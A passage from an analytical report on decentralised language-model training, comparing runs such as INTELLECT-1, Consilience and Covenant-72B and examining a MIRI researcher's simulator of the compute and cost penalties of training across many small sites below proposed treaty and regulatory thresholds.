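We calculated the compute figures as 6 × weights × tokens, and Epoch AI gives the same figure for INTELLECT-1. All three runs used between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the range in which the treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require approval and monitoring. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind, used about a twentieth of the European Union's compute threshold.

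Few of the machines in these runs were home computers. INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 sites, each with eight H100s, or 112 chips in all. Each site in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia data-centre chip. Up to 20 sites contributed to each update, so the run used about 160 of these chips at a time, and at least 70 participants contributed over its course. The sites shared their changes through online storage run by Cloudflare instead of connecting to each other directly.

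Consilience ran on Psyche, a network that Nous Research built for runs of this kind. A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, tracks the state of each run, while the machines send training data directly to one another. Psyche can compress DeMo's messages further by sending only the sign and position of each wave pattern. Nous found that the size of each pattern added practically no useful information, and that leaving it out made messages less than a third as large.

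Nous later moved on from Consilience. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run as a test that had verified large-scale training over internet connections, and announces several new models to be trained in parallel, a move "from provability to performance". *Covenant-72B* still called the run ongoing in March 2026. The table's figure of 1.2 trillion tokens comes from that paper and refers to the version it tested.

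Pluralis's two split models are similar in size to INTELLECT-1. One has 8 billion weights and was trained on 64 chips in four regions, and the other has 7.5 billion and was trained on a volunteer network.

Epoch AI lists the 8-billion-weight model among the largest dispersed runs, alongside INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, with compute between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That range is hard to reconcile with the speed of Pluralis's smaller test, in which eight chips processed 592 tokens per second with a 2-billion-weight model. If each chip performed the same number of operations per second as in that test, 64 chips would need about 33 years to perform 6 × 10^22 FLOP (own calculation). Unless the larger run used much faster chips, its compute was far below Epoch AI's range, and it is better evidence about speed than about the quality of a fully trained model.

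### Time spent waiting

The Covenant-72B paper reports timings for two of the large runs and for an earlier SparseLoCo model with 8 billion weights.

| Run | Sites | H | Computing per round | Exchange per round | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 14 | 100 | 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 82.1% |
| SparseLoCo, 8 billion weights | 15 | 30 | 4.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 95.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 20 | 30 | 20 minutes | 70 seconds | 94.5% |

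Epoch AI gives 7 minutes for INTELLECT-1's exchange instead of 8.3, which would put the run's utilisation at 84%. Depending on which figure is used, waiting lengthened INTELLECT-1's training by 18% to 22%. It lengthened Covenant-72B's by 6% (own calculations).

INTELLECT-1 did this badly even though its sites synchronised less than a third as often as those in the other two runs. At H = 30, with the same chips and exchange time, its utilisation would have been 58%. The 8.3-minute exchange also allows a rough estimate of the speed of its links. A full set of changes is 10 GB at 8 bits per number, so under Google's formula for an efficient exchange among 14 sites, each site would have had to average about 300 megabits per second if it spent the whole time sending data (own calculations).

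Covenant-72B's improvement comes from sending less data. For every block of 4,096 numbers, each site sent only the 64 largest, at 14 bits each, instead of all 4,096 at 32 bits each. This cut each message for the whole model by a factor of 146, from 288 GB to about 2 GB (own calculation).

However, the reported exchange time does not fit the reported link speeds. *Covenant-72B* assumes that each site uploads at no more than 110 megabits per second and downloads at no more than 500. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes 143 seconds, twice the reported average for the whole exchange. Each site also has to download the messages of up to 19 others, which takes about 10 minutes. Utilisation would then be 62% to 67%, depending on whether uploads and downloads overlap (own calculations).

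The figures would roughly agree if the limits applied to each of a site's eight chips rather than to the whole site. Downloading would then take 75 seconds and uploading 18, and each site would have needed several gigabits per second, much faster than a normal home connection. So the 94.5% figure is good evidence for sites with business-grade links, but doubtful evidence for sites with slower ones.

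Utilisation also leaves out how fast the chips run while they are computing, so a run can have 94.5% utilisation while its chips do about a quarter of what they could in theory. In each 20-minute window, a Covenant-72B site processed about 11.8 million tokens, or 5.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip. That is about 24% of a B200's peak of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 for 16-bit numbers (own calculation). This may be partly because every site got the same fixed window, so a site that finished early would have had to wait. Different chips and software also affect the figure, so it doesn't measure the penalty for dispersal.

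Dispersed training can avoid time lost to waiting if machines exchange data while they compute. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that a run on 24 Psyche machines processed 144,000 tokens per second and overlapped all of its communication with computing, so it was effectively as fast as centralised training.

### Work that never reached the model

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, so it needed protection against faulty or dishonest work. A checking system called Gauntlet tested updates on small samples of text and scored each one by how much it lowered the model's loss. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to the site that submitted the update with the improvement on other text. A site whose update helped more with the other text got a negative score, which discouraged sites from copying each other's work. Only the best updates, up to 20 per round, went into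 the model.

On average, 24.4 sites submitted updates in each round, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them, rejecting the other 31%. If the rejected sites had done as much training as the rest, participants would have performed 1.44 times as many operations as went into the model (own calculation: 24.4 ÷ 16.9). The true figure is probably lower, because some of the rejected sites may have copied updates and done little training. Some of the excess was deliberate, because the organisers set rewards so that there were always a few more sites than needed, ready to replace any that dropped out.

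A company that disperses a run across its own data centres doesn't need to reject work in this way, because the loss comes from open participation. The 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP in the table does not include rejected work.

Unsteady participation also disrupted the training schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate along a preset curve. Fewer sites took part in the Covenant-72B run than planned, so each step processed less text and the run needed more steps to reach its planned number of tokens. To allow for this, the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run. After about 110,000 steps, the loss stopped improving, and the team found that reducing the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. Colocated runs sometimes need corrections too, and it is not known how much these corrections affected the finished Covenant-72B model.

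The best available estimate of Covenant-72B's compute multiplier comes from Sarfi and colleagues' test on a model with 2 billion weights, in which the loss was 2.36 with SparseLoCo and 2.34 with ordinary training. Raising the ratio of these losses to the power of 21, the exponent from Google's data, gives a multiplier of about 1.2, or between 1.1 and 1.3 allowing for rounding in the losses. If the multiplier is the same for Covenant-72B, which is 36 times larger, the reported utilisation would make the time multiplier about 1.27, or 1.83 if all the rejected updates are counted as real work (own calculations).

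### Runs between large sites

The losses are smaller when one company trains a model at two large sites with a fast link. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-weight Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data centre, then on the same number of chips split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the two sites and back.

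NVIDIA did not use DiLoCo. The two sites synchronised in the ordinary way, but with less traffic between them:

1. The chips at each site first combined their gradients with one another.
2. Only the combined gradients crossed the long link.
3. Each site then distributed the result among its own chips.

The software also divided the long-distance transfer into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing. The chips ran at 49% of their theoretical maximum speed, compared with 51% at the single site, which gives a time multiplier of about 1.04 (own calculation: 51 ÷ 49). Because this is ordinary training, the compute multiplier should be 1, although NVIDIA measured only speed, not model quality.

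NVIDIA does not give the capacity of the link, so it is unclear how widely this result applies. In Google's simulation, ordinary training of a 405-billion-weight model needed more than 300 gigabits per second to reach 95% utilisation. NVIDIA's run may have needed less, but it provides little evidence about sites on ordinary internet connections.

Core Automation, an AI company, tested a much slower link over a much longer distance. It reported training a mixture-of-experts model of roughly 32 billion weights across two clusters 9,000 miles apart, connected at 25 gigabits per second. Sending a full set of weight changes at 32 bits per number would take about 41 seconds at that speed (own calculation). That is far too long to wait after every step, but manageable if the clusters synchronise rarely.

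The company compared the run with standard training at equal compute. The dispersed run did slightly better, finishing with about 1% fewer bits per byte, a measure of prediction error that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. With the exponent from Google's data, a 1% lower loss corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 0.81 (own calculation), although that exponent comes from a different kind of model.

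Distance itself probably doesn't improve training. In Google's experiments, DiLoCo with two replicas also beat ordinary training, but DiLoCo with one replica did just as well, so the gain came from the outer optimiser. Core Automation's gain is about five times larger than Google's at 10 billion weights. If Core Automation's method also changes the optimiser, a colocated cluster could use the same improvement, and the fair multiplier would be closer to 1 or above it.

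Google's cross-country test in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* involved eight groups of chips, but it measured only speed.

### Why finished models are hard to compare

None of the three large internet runs had a colocated twin, a second model trained on the same data with the same settings in one cluster. The obvious reason is that a twin roughly doubles the cost of the experiment. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a twin of Covenant-72B would cost around $500,000 (own calculation).

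Developers who have no twin run compare their model with an existing one of similar size or compute. *Covenant-72B* does this for six models on seven standard tests. The team ran all the tests itself under the same conditions, which removes one source of error. The averages and compute figures in the table below are this report's own calculations. MMLU is a knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

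| Model | Training | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Dispersed | 0.6 | 57.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Colocated | 0.8 | 61.3 | 41.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Dispersed | 2.9 | 49.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Dispersed | 4.8 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 | Colocated | 5.5 | 69.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | Colocated | 8.4 | 71.3 | 65.6 |

These scores reflect all the differences between the models, not just dispersal. Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored nearly nine points lower, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. Both runs were dispersed, so dispersal alone cannot explain the gap.

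Several other factors may explain Consilience's low scores. It used a different optimiser, and its training data included code and text in many languages, while these tests are mainly in English. If the run was unfinished, the tested version may also have missed the final stage of training, when developers lower the learning rate and often switch to better data, which can raise scores considerably. The table therefore doesn't establish that DeMo wasted most of Consilience's compute, though it gives no evidence that the penalty was small.

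INTELLECT-1's result is more worrying because it was the newer model. Llama-2-7B, which came out more than a year earlier and used about 1.4 times as much compute, beat it on all seven tests, by 3.6 points on average and by 9 on MMLU. Better data and methods should have given INTELLECT-1 an advantage, so dispersal, a weaker recipe or both probably lowered its scores. The scores don't show how much each contributed.

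Epoch AI makes a more favourable comparison. It estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score around 98 on its index of model ability, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released at about the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute. But the Qwen model specialises in programming and has less than a sixth as many weights, so the two models still differ in training data and size.

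### Did Covenant-72B match Llama 2 with fewer tokens?

The strongest claim for training over the internet is that Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as many tokens. If the models differed only in how their chips were connected, this would mean dispersal had saved compute.

The scores support only part of the claim. Covenant-72B was ahead on MMLU and on the easier of two sets of science questions. Llama-2-70B was ahead on the other five tests, and its average over all seven was 1.8 points higher. The Covenant-72B team calls its model "competitive", which is fair given that it used 57% as much compute as Llama-2-70B (own calculation).

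However, K2, an open model trained in a conventional cluster with a different recipe from Llama 2's, achieved nearly the same saving, so dispersal is not needed to explain the result. K2 used 65% as much compute as Llama-2-70B and scored 65.5 on MMLU, compared with 65.6. Its average was two points lower, much like Covenant-72B's.

Differences in training data probably explain much of this. Covenant-72B learned mainly from DCLM, a collection of web text released in 2024, the year after Llama 2. It then trained on about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code, mathematics and synthetic text, which may help particularly with tests like MMLU. The two models also use different tokenisers, so a token does not represent the same amount of text for both.

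The Covenant-72B team agrees that the comparisons are not fully controlled. It suggests that its model scored lower on some tests mainly because of differences in data and training recipes, rather than the internet links. Those differences could equally explain why the model scored higher on other tests.

By a rough calculation, this comparison could hide a fivefold compute penalty. Rahman assumed that training methods had recently become three times as efficient each year. Covenant-72B was trained about two years after Llama 2, so a colocated run using the newer methods might have matched Llama-2-70B with a ninth of its compute. Covenant-72B used 57% of Llama-2-70B's compute, or about five times that amount (own calculation: 0.57 × 9). The threefold rate may be too high for a small developer without access to the leading companies' methods. Even so, the scores are compatible with a compute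 multiplier of either 1 or 5, so they cannot be used to estimate it.

K2 is a closer match to Covenant-72B than Llama 2 is. It has a similar number of weights and used 15% more compute, yet the two models' average scores differ by only 0.3 points. That makes a very large penalty less likely, but only if the two teams' data and training recipes were about equally good.

The finished chatbots suggest that the recipes differed considerably. Covenant's chatbot beat K2's by 19 points on a test of following instructions and by 7 on competition mathematics, but trailed by 15 on both school mathematics and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This mixed pattern doesn't look like the general decline that Acker and colleagues saw in their small DiLoCo chatbot. But the developers also chose different material for the chatbot training, which could hide such a decline or produce other differences.

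The Covenant-72B team mentions one comparison on equal data. In small experiments, SparseLoCo also outperformed ordinary AdamW training on the tests where the large model did best. This comparison is more relevant than the one with Llama 2, but it covers only some of the tests and uses models with far fewer than 72 billion weights.

### Controlled and loose comparisons

In a controlled comparison, the same developer trains the same model by both dispersed and centralised methods. Nous Research did this with Hermes 4.3, and the dispersed version, trained on Psyche, outperformed the centralised one on a group of tests. But Hermes models start from another developer's finished model, so this is weak evidence about training from scratch. In the loose comparisons, two developers trained different models, usually on different data.

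The controlled results are all favourable, but most measure only speed. Only one measures quality in a large model trained from scratch, and that run used two sites. The large internet runs with many sites appear only among the loose comparisons. Score differences are in percentage points on the seven tests.

| Comparison | Dispersed run | Compared with | Result for the dispersed run |
|---|---|---|---|
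| Controlled, speed | NVIDIA, 340 billion weights, two sites | Same model at one site | 4% longer |
| Controlled, speed | Google, 12 billion weights, eight groups of chips | Same set-up in one data centre | Steps about as long |
| Controlled, speed | Pluralis, 8 billion weights, four regions | Same model in one region | About as fast |
| Controlled, quality | Core Automation, 32 billion weights, two sites | Standard training, equal compute | About 1% fewer bits per byte |
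| Controlled, quality | Hermes 4.3, 24 machines, later training only | Same model trained centrally | Better test results |
| Loose | INTELLECT-1 | Llama-2-7B, 1.4 times the compute | 3.6 points lower |
| Loose | INTELLECT-1 | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, similar compute | Similar on Epoch AI's index |
| Loose | Consilience 40B | Llama-2-7B, 0.3 times the compute | 12.3 points lower |
| Loose | Covenant-72B | K2, 1.15 times the compute | 0.3 points higher |
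| Loose | Covenant-72B | Llama-2-70B, 1.8 times the compute | 1.8 points lower |

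## How fast does the penalty grow with the size of the run and the number of sites?

Splitting a run between two or four large sites takes little extra compute, but a large run on small sites could need hundreds or thousands of replicas. Experiments haven't gone that far. *Covenant-72B* used about 20 sites, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* reached 128 replicas, but with a model of only 178 million weights. Estimates for bigger runs therefore extrapolate from small numbers of replicas.

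### Two simple extrapolations

Epoch AI estimates that eight nodes need 1.5 times the compute of one, and says that "naively" 10,000 nodes would need 6 times. That result follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute by 1.5, since 10,000 is 8^4.43 and 1.5^4.43 is 6.0. Under this rule, M nodes need M^0.195 times the compute of one (own calculation).

The second extrapolation uses the formula that *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* fitted to all of Google's DiLoCo runs at once:

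L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Converting it into compute takes three steps (own calculation):

1. Training compute C is again 120N², so the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.0493.
2. Going from one replica to M replicas multiplies the loss by M^0.0116.
3. To cancel that rise, compute has to grow by a factor k such that k^0.0493 = M^0.0116. This gives k = M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0493), or about M^0.24.

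For 10,000 replicas, k is about 9 relative to one-replica DiLoCo. One-replica DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training in Google's tests, so the multiplier relative to ordinary training would be a little lower.

For a given number of sites, this formula gives the same percentage rise in loss at every model size, so a larger run has a larger penalty only because it needs more sites. If the size of each site and the duration of the run stay fixed, the number of sites, M, grows in proportion to the operations performed, T. If Q is the compute of an equally good colocated run, then T = Q × M^0.24, so T grows as Q^1.31. Matching a colocated run ten times larger would take about 20 times the operations, so the compute multiplier, T/Q, doubles with each tenfold increase in Q (own calculation).

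A power law may not be the right formula, but the version that gave Charles and colleagues their best predictions fails at 10,000 sites. It puts the number of replicas, M, in the exponent of the model size, N. If the coefficient on M were large enough to match the measured difference between one and eight replicas, the exponent would be positive at 10,000, and the formula would predict that larger models do worse than small ones (own calculation).

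### The penalty for the next eightfold increase

Both power laws assume that each doubling of the number of replicas raises the loss by the same percentage. Newer experiments contradict this, at least for small models. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, going from one to two replicas of a 512-million-weight model raised DiLoCo's loss by 0.3%. Later doublings raised it by 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.5% (own calculation from the reported losses), whereas Google's formula predicts 0.8% for every doubling.

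The next table shows how the penalty changes between 8 and 64 replicas. The measured results are for models with 512 million weights and come from the same paper and from Belilovsky and colleagues.

| | Rise in loss | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rule | – | 1.5 |
| Google's formula | 2.4% | 1.6 |
| DiLoCo with AdamW | 7.0% | 4.2 |
| IsoLoCo | 4.1% | 2.3 |
| DiLoCo with SOAP | 2.7% | 1.8 |
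| DiLoCo with SPlus | 1.4% | 1.3 |

We calculated the measured rises ourselves and converted them into compute using the exponent of 21 from Google's data. The extrapolations are far too optimistic for a model of this size with AdamW, which Google used. They are about right with the newest optimisers, although SPlus has a worse baseline than SOAP. The choice of optimiser therefore matters more than the choice between Epoch AI's 6 and Google's 9.

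The penalty also depends on model size. With AdamW, the same increase from 8 to 64 replicas multiplied the compute by 5.3 at 178 million weights and by 4.2 at 512 million (own calculation). In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, eight learners matched ordinary training on standard tests at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, so even the starting figure of 1.5 for eight nodes may be too high for models of this size. However, this comparison uses test scores, and there is no equivalent for 64 replicas.

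The underlying problem may be how little text each replica processes per step. When these experiments used 128 replicas, each processed only about 4,100 tokens per step. If DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens were split across 10,000 sites, each site would process about 6,300 (own calculation). A run on that many sites could therefore have very noisy gradients even with a large model, unless its developer used much larger batches.

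Some methods for hiding communication also get worse as replicas are added. *LACCO* (2026) compares several of them on a model of 134 million weights. Eager DiLoCo, which lets an exchange overlap with a whole round of training, had a loss 0.2% above standard DiLoCo's with two replicas and 9.6% above it with 16 (own calculation). The paper's own method stayed within 1% throughout. The researchers did not retune the settings for each number of replicas, which may have exaggerated the differences.

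### Rahman's model

The third extrapolation comes from a simulator built by Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It estimates the cost of training large models on sites below the registration threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. The main results assume 100-megabit links and a run of up to 740 days, the limit he calculated for a world under the treaty.

The model multiplies the operations performed by several efficiency factors. Each is a number between 0 and 1, and 1 means no loss.

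| Factor | Loss it represents | Range or typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation interval | Replicas drift apart during the H steps between exchanges | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Compression | Sites send approximate changes | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
| Replica divergence | The average of many replicas' changes is a worse update | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| Activation compression | Sites that share one model pass approximate activations | 1 if the model is not split, 0.56 in a pessimistic case with eight stages |
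| Over-training | The model is too small for the compute | 0.21 to 0.98 |

The first four factors multiply to give an overall efficiency, η. The synchronisation factor is 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between synchronisations and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so synchronising every 50 steps gives a factor of about 0.91.

The over-training factor, χ, is then applied because small sites limit the size of the model. The result, which Rahman calls quality-adjusted compute, is the compute that a colocated run with the best model size would need to produce an equally good model.

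In his example for 10^25 FLOP, the chips perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. An efficiency of 0.37 reduces these to 1.0 × 10^25, and an over-training factor of 0.625 reduces them further, to 6.4 × 10^24. The compute multiplier is therefore 1 ÷ (0.37 × 0.625), or 4.3 (own calculation).

If we leave out over-training, we can compare Rahman's model with the two power laws. The table shows how many times more operations a dispersed run needs.

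| Sites | Epoch AI's rule | Google's formula | Rahman (1 ÷ η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 34 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 101 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 625 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 8.8 | about 15 |

The figures are this report's own calculations, and the last one extends the average trend in Rahman's earlier rows. His estimates are the highest at every size, partly because they also include losses from compression and from the synchronisation interval. The models in his rows grow from 91 billion to 250 billion weights, which should reduce the penalty, so at a fixed model size the penalty should rise even faster with the number of sites.

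### Costs by scale

Rahman gives the upfront hardware cost of each run, which is the price of the chips multiplied by 1.64 to cover the rest of the servers and by 1.23 to cover the rest of the cluster. Calculating a cost multiplier also requires the cost of an equally good colocated run.

The baseline here uses the same prices and the same 740 days (own calculation):

1. An H100 at his price of $25,000 costs about $50,400 with its share of the other equipment.
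2. It can perform at most 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it performs 5.1 × 10^22 in 740 days.
3. A colocated run therefore needs about $1.0 million of hardware for every 10^24 FLOP.

The 40% is inferred from Rahman's results and reproduces the compute in every row where each site holds a whole model. The baseline also agrees with his statement that reaching 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much when the training is dispersed. That comparison counts compute before the over-training adjustment.

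In the next table, compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP. The rows named after models match those models' training compute, which is estimated for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Scale | Operations performed | After efficiency losses | Quality-adjusted | Hardware cost | Compute multiplier | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | $1.6M | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 | $6.3M | 1.7 | 1.9 |
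| 10^25 FLOP | 28 | 10 | 6.4 | $31M | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 | 82 | 21 | 7.8 | $91M | 10.5 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 250 | 38 | 12 | $441M | 20 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 66 | 19 | $2,320M | 8 | 120 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 250 | 100 | 21 | $3,800M | 12 | 180 |

The operations performed and both multipliers are this report's calculations. The multipliers compare runs that produce equally good models, so the colocated run in each row uses the amount of compute shown in the "quality-adjusted" column.

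The penalty is small at 10^24 FLOP but grows quickly. Between that row and the GPT-4 row, quality-adjusted compute rises 6-fold and cost rises 57-fold, partly because the losses compound. A less efficient run needs more operations, and if the sites cannot hold a larger model, the extra operations go into training the same model on more data, which over-trains it further.

The cost multipliers up to the Llama row are somewhat higher than the compute multipliers because the dispersed runs use chips that cost more per operation.

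### Why the two largest runs cost so much

At 10^26 FLOP, the printed efficiency and over-training factors are 0.39 and 0.21, which imply a multiplier of 12. But the cost is 180 times the baseline, 15 times the implied multiplier.

The chips appear to be idle most of the time. At 40% of its maximum speed, the hardware in this row could perform about 3.8 × 10^27 operations in 740 days, but it performs only about 7% of that, or 2.5 × 10^26 (the reported compute divided by the efficiency). The paper's over-training ratio for this row matches the smaller number (own calculations). The idle time raises the cost multiplier but not the compute multiplier.

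The likely cause is that the two largest runs split the model between sites, so each site must wait at every step for its partner's activations to arrive over a 100-megabit link. A separate row for a 10-megabit link supports this explanation. That run also splits the model, and its chips perform only about 1% of the operations they could. Making the link 10 times slower cuts the work done by a factor of about 7 (own calculation).

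Rahman does not discuss this gap. The $3.8 billion figure therefore depends heavily on how well the simulator represents split models, the part with the least experimental support. For example, Pluralis reported almost no slowdown from 80-megabit links when it split a small model and compressed its activations 100-fold.

### Crossing a threshold is cheaper than matching a model

Rahman concludes that developers could exceed the proposed treaty's threshold with $1.6 million of hardware, the EU AI Act's with $31 million, and that of California's SB 53 with $3.8 billion. These figures are based on the compute left after efficiency losses, but the thresholds also include wasted operations.

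By that count, crossing the thresholds is much cheaper. In the GPT-4 row, 8.2 × 10^25 operations cost $91 million, or about $1.1 million per 10^24 operations. At that rate, 10^25 operations would cost about $11 million and 10^26 about $110 million, close to the colocated costs of $10 million and $100 million (own calculations).

The EU threshold was meant to catch models as good as those from a colocated run of 10^25 FLOP. Producing such a model in a dispersed run would cost roughly $220 million, about 20 times the cost of performing 10^25 operations (own calculation, interpolating between the GPT-4 and Llama rows on a logarithmic scale). The run in the GPT-4 row uses eight times the compute of the threshold, but its model is only as good as one from a colocated run below the threshold.

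### Link speed

The table below shows how Rahman's estimate for 10^25 FLOP changes with link speed. We calculated the cost multipliers ourselves, using the same baseline as before.

| Link speed | Quality-adjusted compute (10^24 FLOP) | Hardware cost | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | 9.5 | $2,790M | about 300 |
| 30 Mb/s | 6.2 | $119M | 19 |
| 100 Mb/s | 6.4 | $31M | 4.8 |
| 300 Mb/s | 4.5 | $19M | 4.1 |
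| 1 Gb/s | 5.7 | $13M | 2.3 |

At the average American home upload speed of 57 megabits per second, the cost is $31 million, the same as at 100. At the Chinese average of 47 it is $34 million, and it rises steeply only below that. Rahman points out that a site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware can easily afford a better connection, so most developers can avoid the costs in the top rows of the table.

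The estimate for fast links may be too optimistic. The simulator gives an efficiency of 0.82 for 16 sites that synchronise every 2 steps over a 1-gigabit link, but only 0.60 for 7 sites that synchronise every 19 steps over a 100-megabit link, even though fewer replicas should lose less efficiency. The synchronisation factor accounts for only a few percentage points of this difference, so in the simulator, frequent synchronisation must also remove most of the replica penalty.

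Belilovsky and colleagues, however, found that most of the penalty remained even when they averaged 64 small replicas after every step. If large models behave the same way, faster links will reduce waiting but recover less quality than the simulator predicts.

### Site size and memory

Larger sites mean fewer replicas for the same total number of chips. Under Google's formula, making every site ten times larger cuts the operations needed by a factor of 1.7 (own calculation: 10^0.24). Larger sites also usually have more memory, which allows a larger model and reduces over-training. Rahman finds that costs rise much less at the upper end if larger sites are available, but gives no figures.

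The penalty for replicas may not apply to the largest companies. Rahman cites a design in which 4,800 kilometres of fibre join 23 large data centres that draw 10 gigawatts in total. Such links might be fast enough for ordinary training, which has a compute multiplier of 1 however many sites take part.

Memory affects the penalty separately from computing speed. Rahman therefore proposes that the treaty limit the memory of unregistered sites as well as their computing power. The memory limit would reduce the largest model a site could hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. He estimates that developing a model with 10^25 FLOP would then cost roughly 50% more, and that equal quality would require about five times as many sites.

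These two estimates are hard to reconcile. At his prices, a site that meets the limit costs almost as much as one that exceeds it, so five times as many sites should cost more than four times as much (own calculation). The 50% probably refers to the cost of performing the operations, while the fivefold increase refers to the number of sites needed for an equally good model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, says that the limit "nearly doubles" the cost of training frontier-scale models. The limit clearly raises the cost of training, but it is unclear by how much.

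### How reliable is the model?

The simulator's main factors come from experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion weights. Rahman says his conclusions extend these results by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of replicas. He considers most of the extrapolations pessimistic, but expects the exact values to be substantially uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. More cautious assumptions about activation compression would cut quality-adjusted compute by 49% for runs that split the model into eight stages across 2,000 sites.

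Experiments with more replicas now exist, but only for small models. For 96 replicas of a 512-million-weight model, the results of Belilovsky and colleagues imply a compute multiplier of about 10 with AdamW, or 2.2 with the best of the newer optimisers (own calculation). Rahman's figure of 3.9 for 101 sites falls between these and seems plausible for a large model, but a developer who uses the newer optimisers could achieve a lower multiplier.

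Rahman treats *Covenant-72B* as confirmation of the simulator's predictions at 72 billion weights, because the model matched Llama-2-70B with fewer training tokens. The match is weak evidence, because the scores are compatible with a compute multiplier of either 1 or 5. The run also had only about 20 sites, so it is not a test of the predictions for hundreds of sites.

The simulator may underestimate the penalty for long synchronisation intervals. Its formula subtracts the same amount of efficiency each time the interval, H, doubles. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, doubling H from 30 to 60 raised the loss of a small model by 0.2%, but the next two doublings raised it by 0.6% and 1.1% (own calculation). The simulator also assumes that larger models tolerate long intervals better, as Google found for H up to 300. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite when H rises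 to 1,000. The change had little effect at 160 million weights but did noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model used different training data, so size may not be the only reason. These problems would affect few of Rahman's runs, because the longest interval in his results is 61 steps.

A shortage of data is a bigger problem. Rahman assumes that the developer never runs out of new text and says that his largest runs need tens of trillions of tokens, but his figures imply far more. The run at 10^26 FLOP performs about 2.5 × 10^26 operations on a model of 180 billion weights. At 6 operations per weight per token, that is about 235 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 29 trillion for the 10^25 row, 85 trillion for GPT-4's scale and 166 trillion for Llama's (own calculations). According to Thérien and colleagues, the largest existing runs used 10 to 40 trillion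 tokens, and estimates of all available data reach 300 trillion. Above 10^25 FLOP, most developers would therefore have to repeat data. A model learns less from text each time it is repeated, so the true multipliers would be higher than those in the table.

The over-training factor may overstate the penalty, because developers often over-train on purpose. Rahman calls his adjustment excessively pessimistic when over-training is modest. Without any over-training penalty, the cost multiplier would fall from 4.8 to 3.0 at 10^25 FLOP and from 12 to 4.3 at GPT-4's scale (own calculation). Ignoring the penalty is harder to justify at GPT-4's scale, where the model trains on 21 times the optimal amount of data.

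The factor also seems to count some losses twice. In the 10^25 row, the model is over-trained 7-fold if every operation is included, but the simulator already treats 63% of those operations as wasted. If only the useful operations are included, over-training is about 2.6-fold (own calculation: 7 × 0.37), and the penalty is smaller.

The simulator minimizes the cost of reaching a given amount of compute, measured before the over-training adjustment, and this isn't always the cheapest way to get a good model. With a 300-megabit link, for example, it selects a cheaper run than with a 100-megabit link, but the resulting model is worse. A developer who cared about quality would choose differently, so the multipliers at equal quality are probably somewhat too high for this reason as well.

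Some of these errors make the estimates too high and others make them too low, and they matter most for the largest runs. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimate of 1.3 involves only two sites and hardly any over-training, and it is at least as high as we would expect from Google's measurements for two replicas. At 10^25 FLOP, a cost multiplier of roughly 3 to 5 is reasonable for small sites on 100-megabit links. The figures for the two largest runs, 120 and 180, are so high mainly because the simulator finds no efficient way to train at that scale on such small sites.

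## What does the penalty come to in money and in delay?

Converting a multiplier into a sum of money requires a price for the colocated run. The training run for Marin's model of 535 billion weights is a useful one to price because its developers publish details of the training as it happens. Marin began at Stanford University, and the non-profit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers.

### What a colocated run costs

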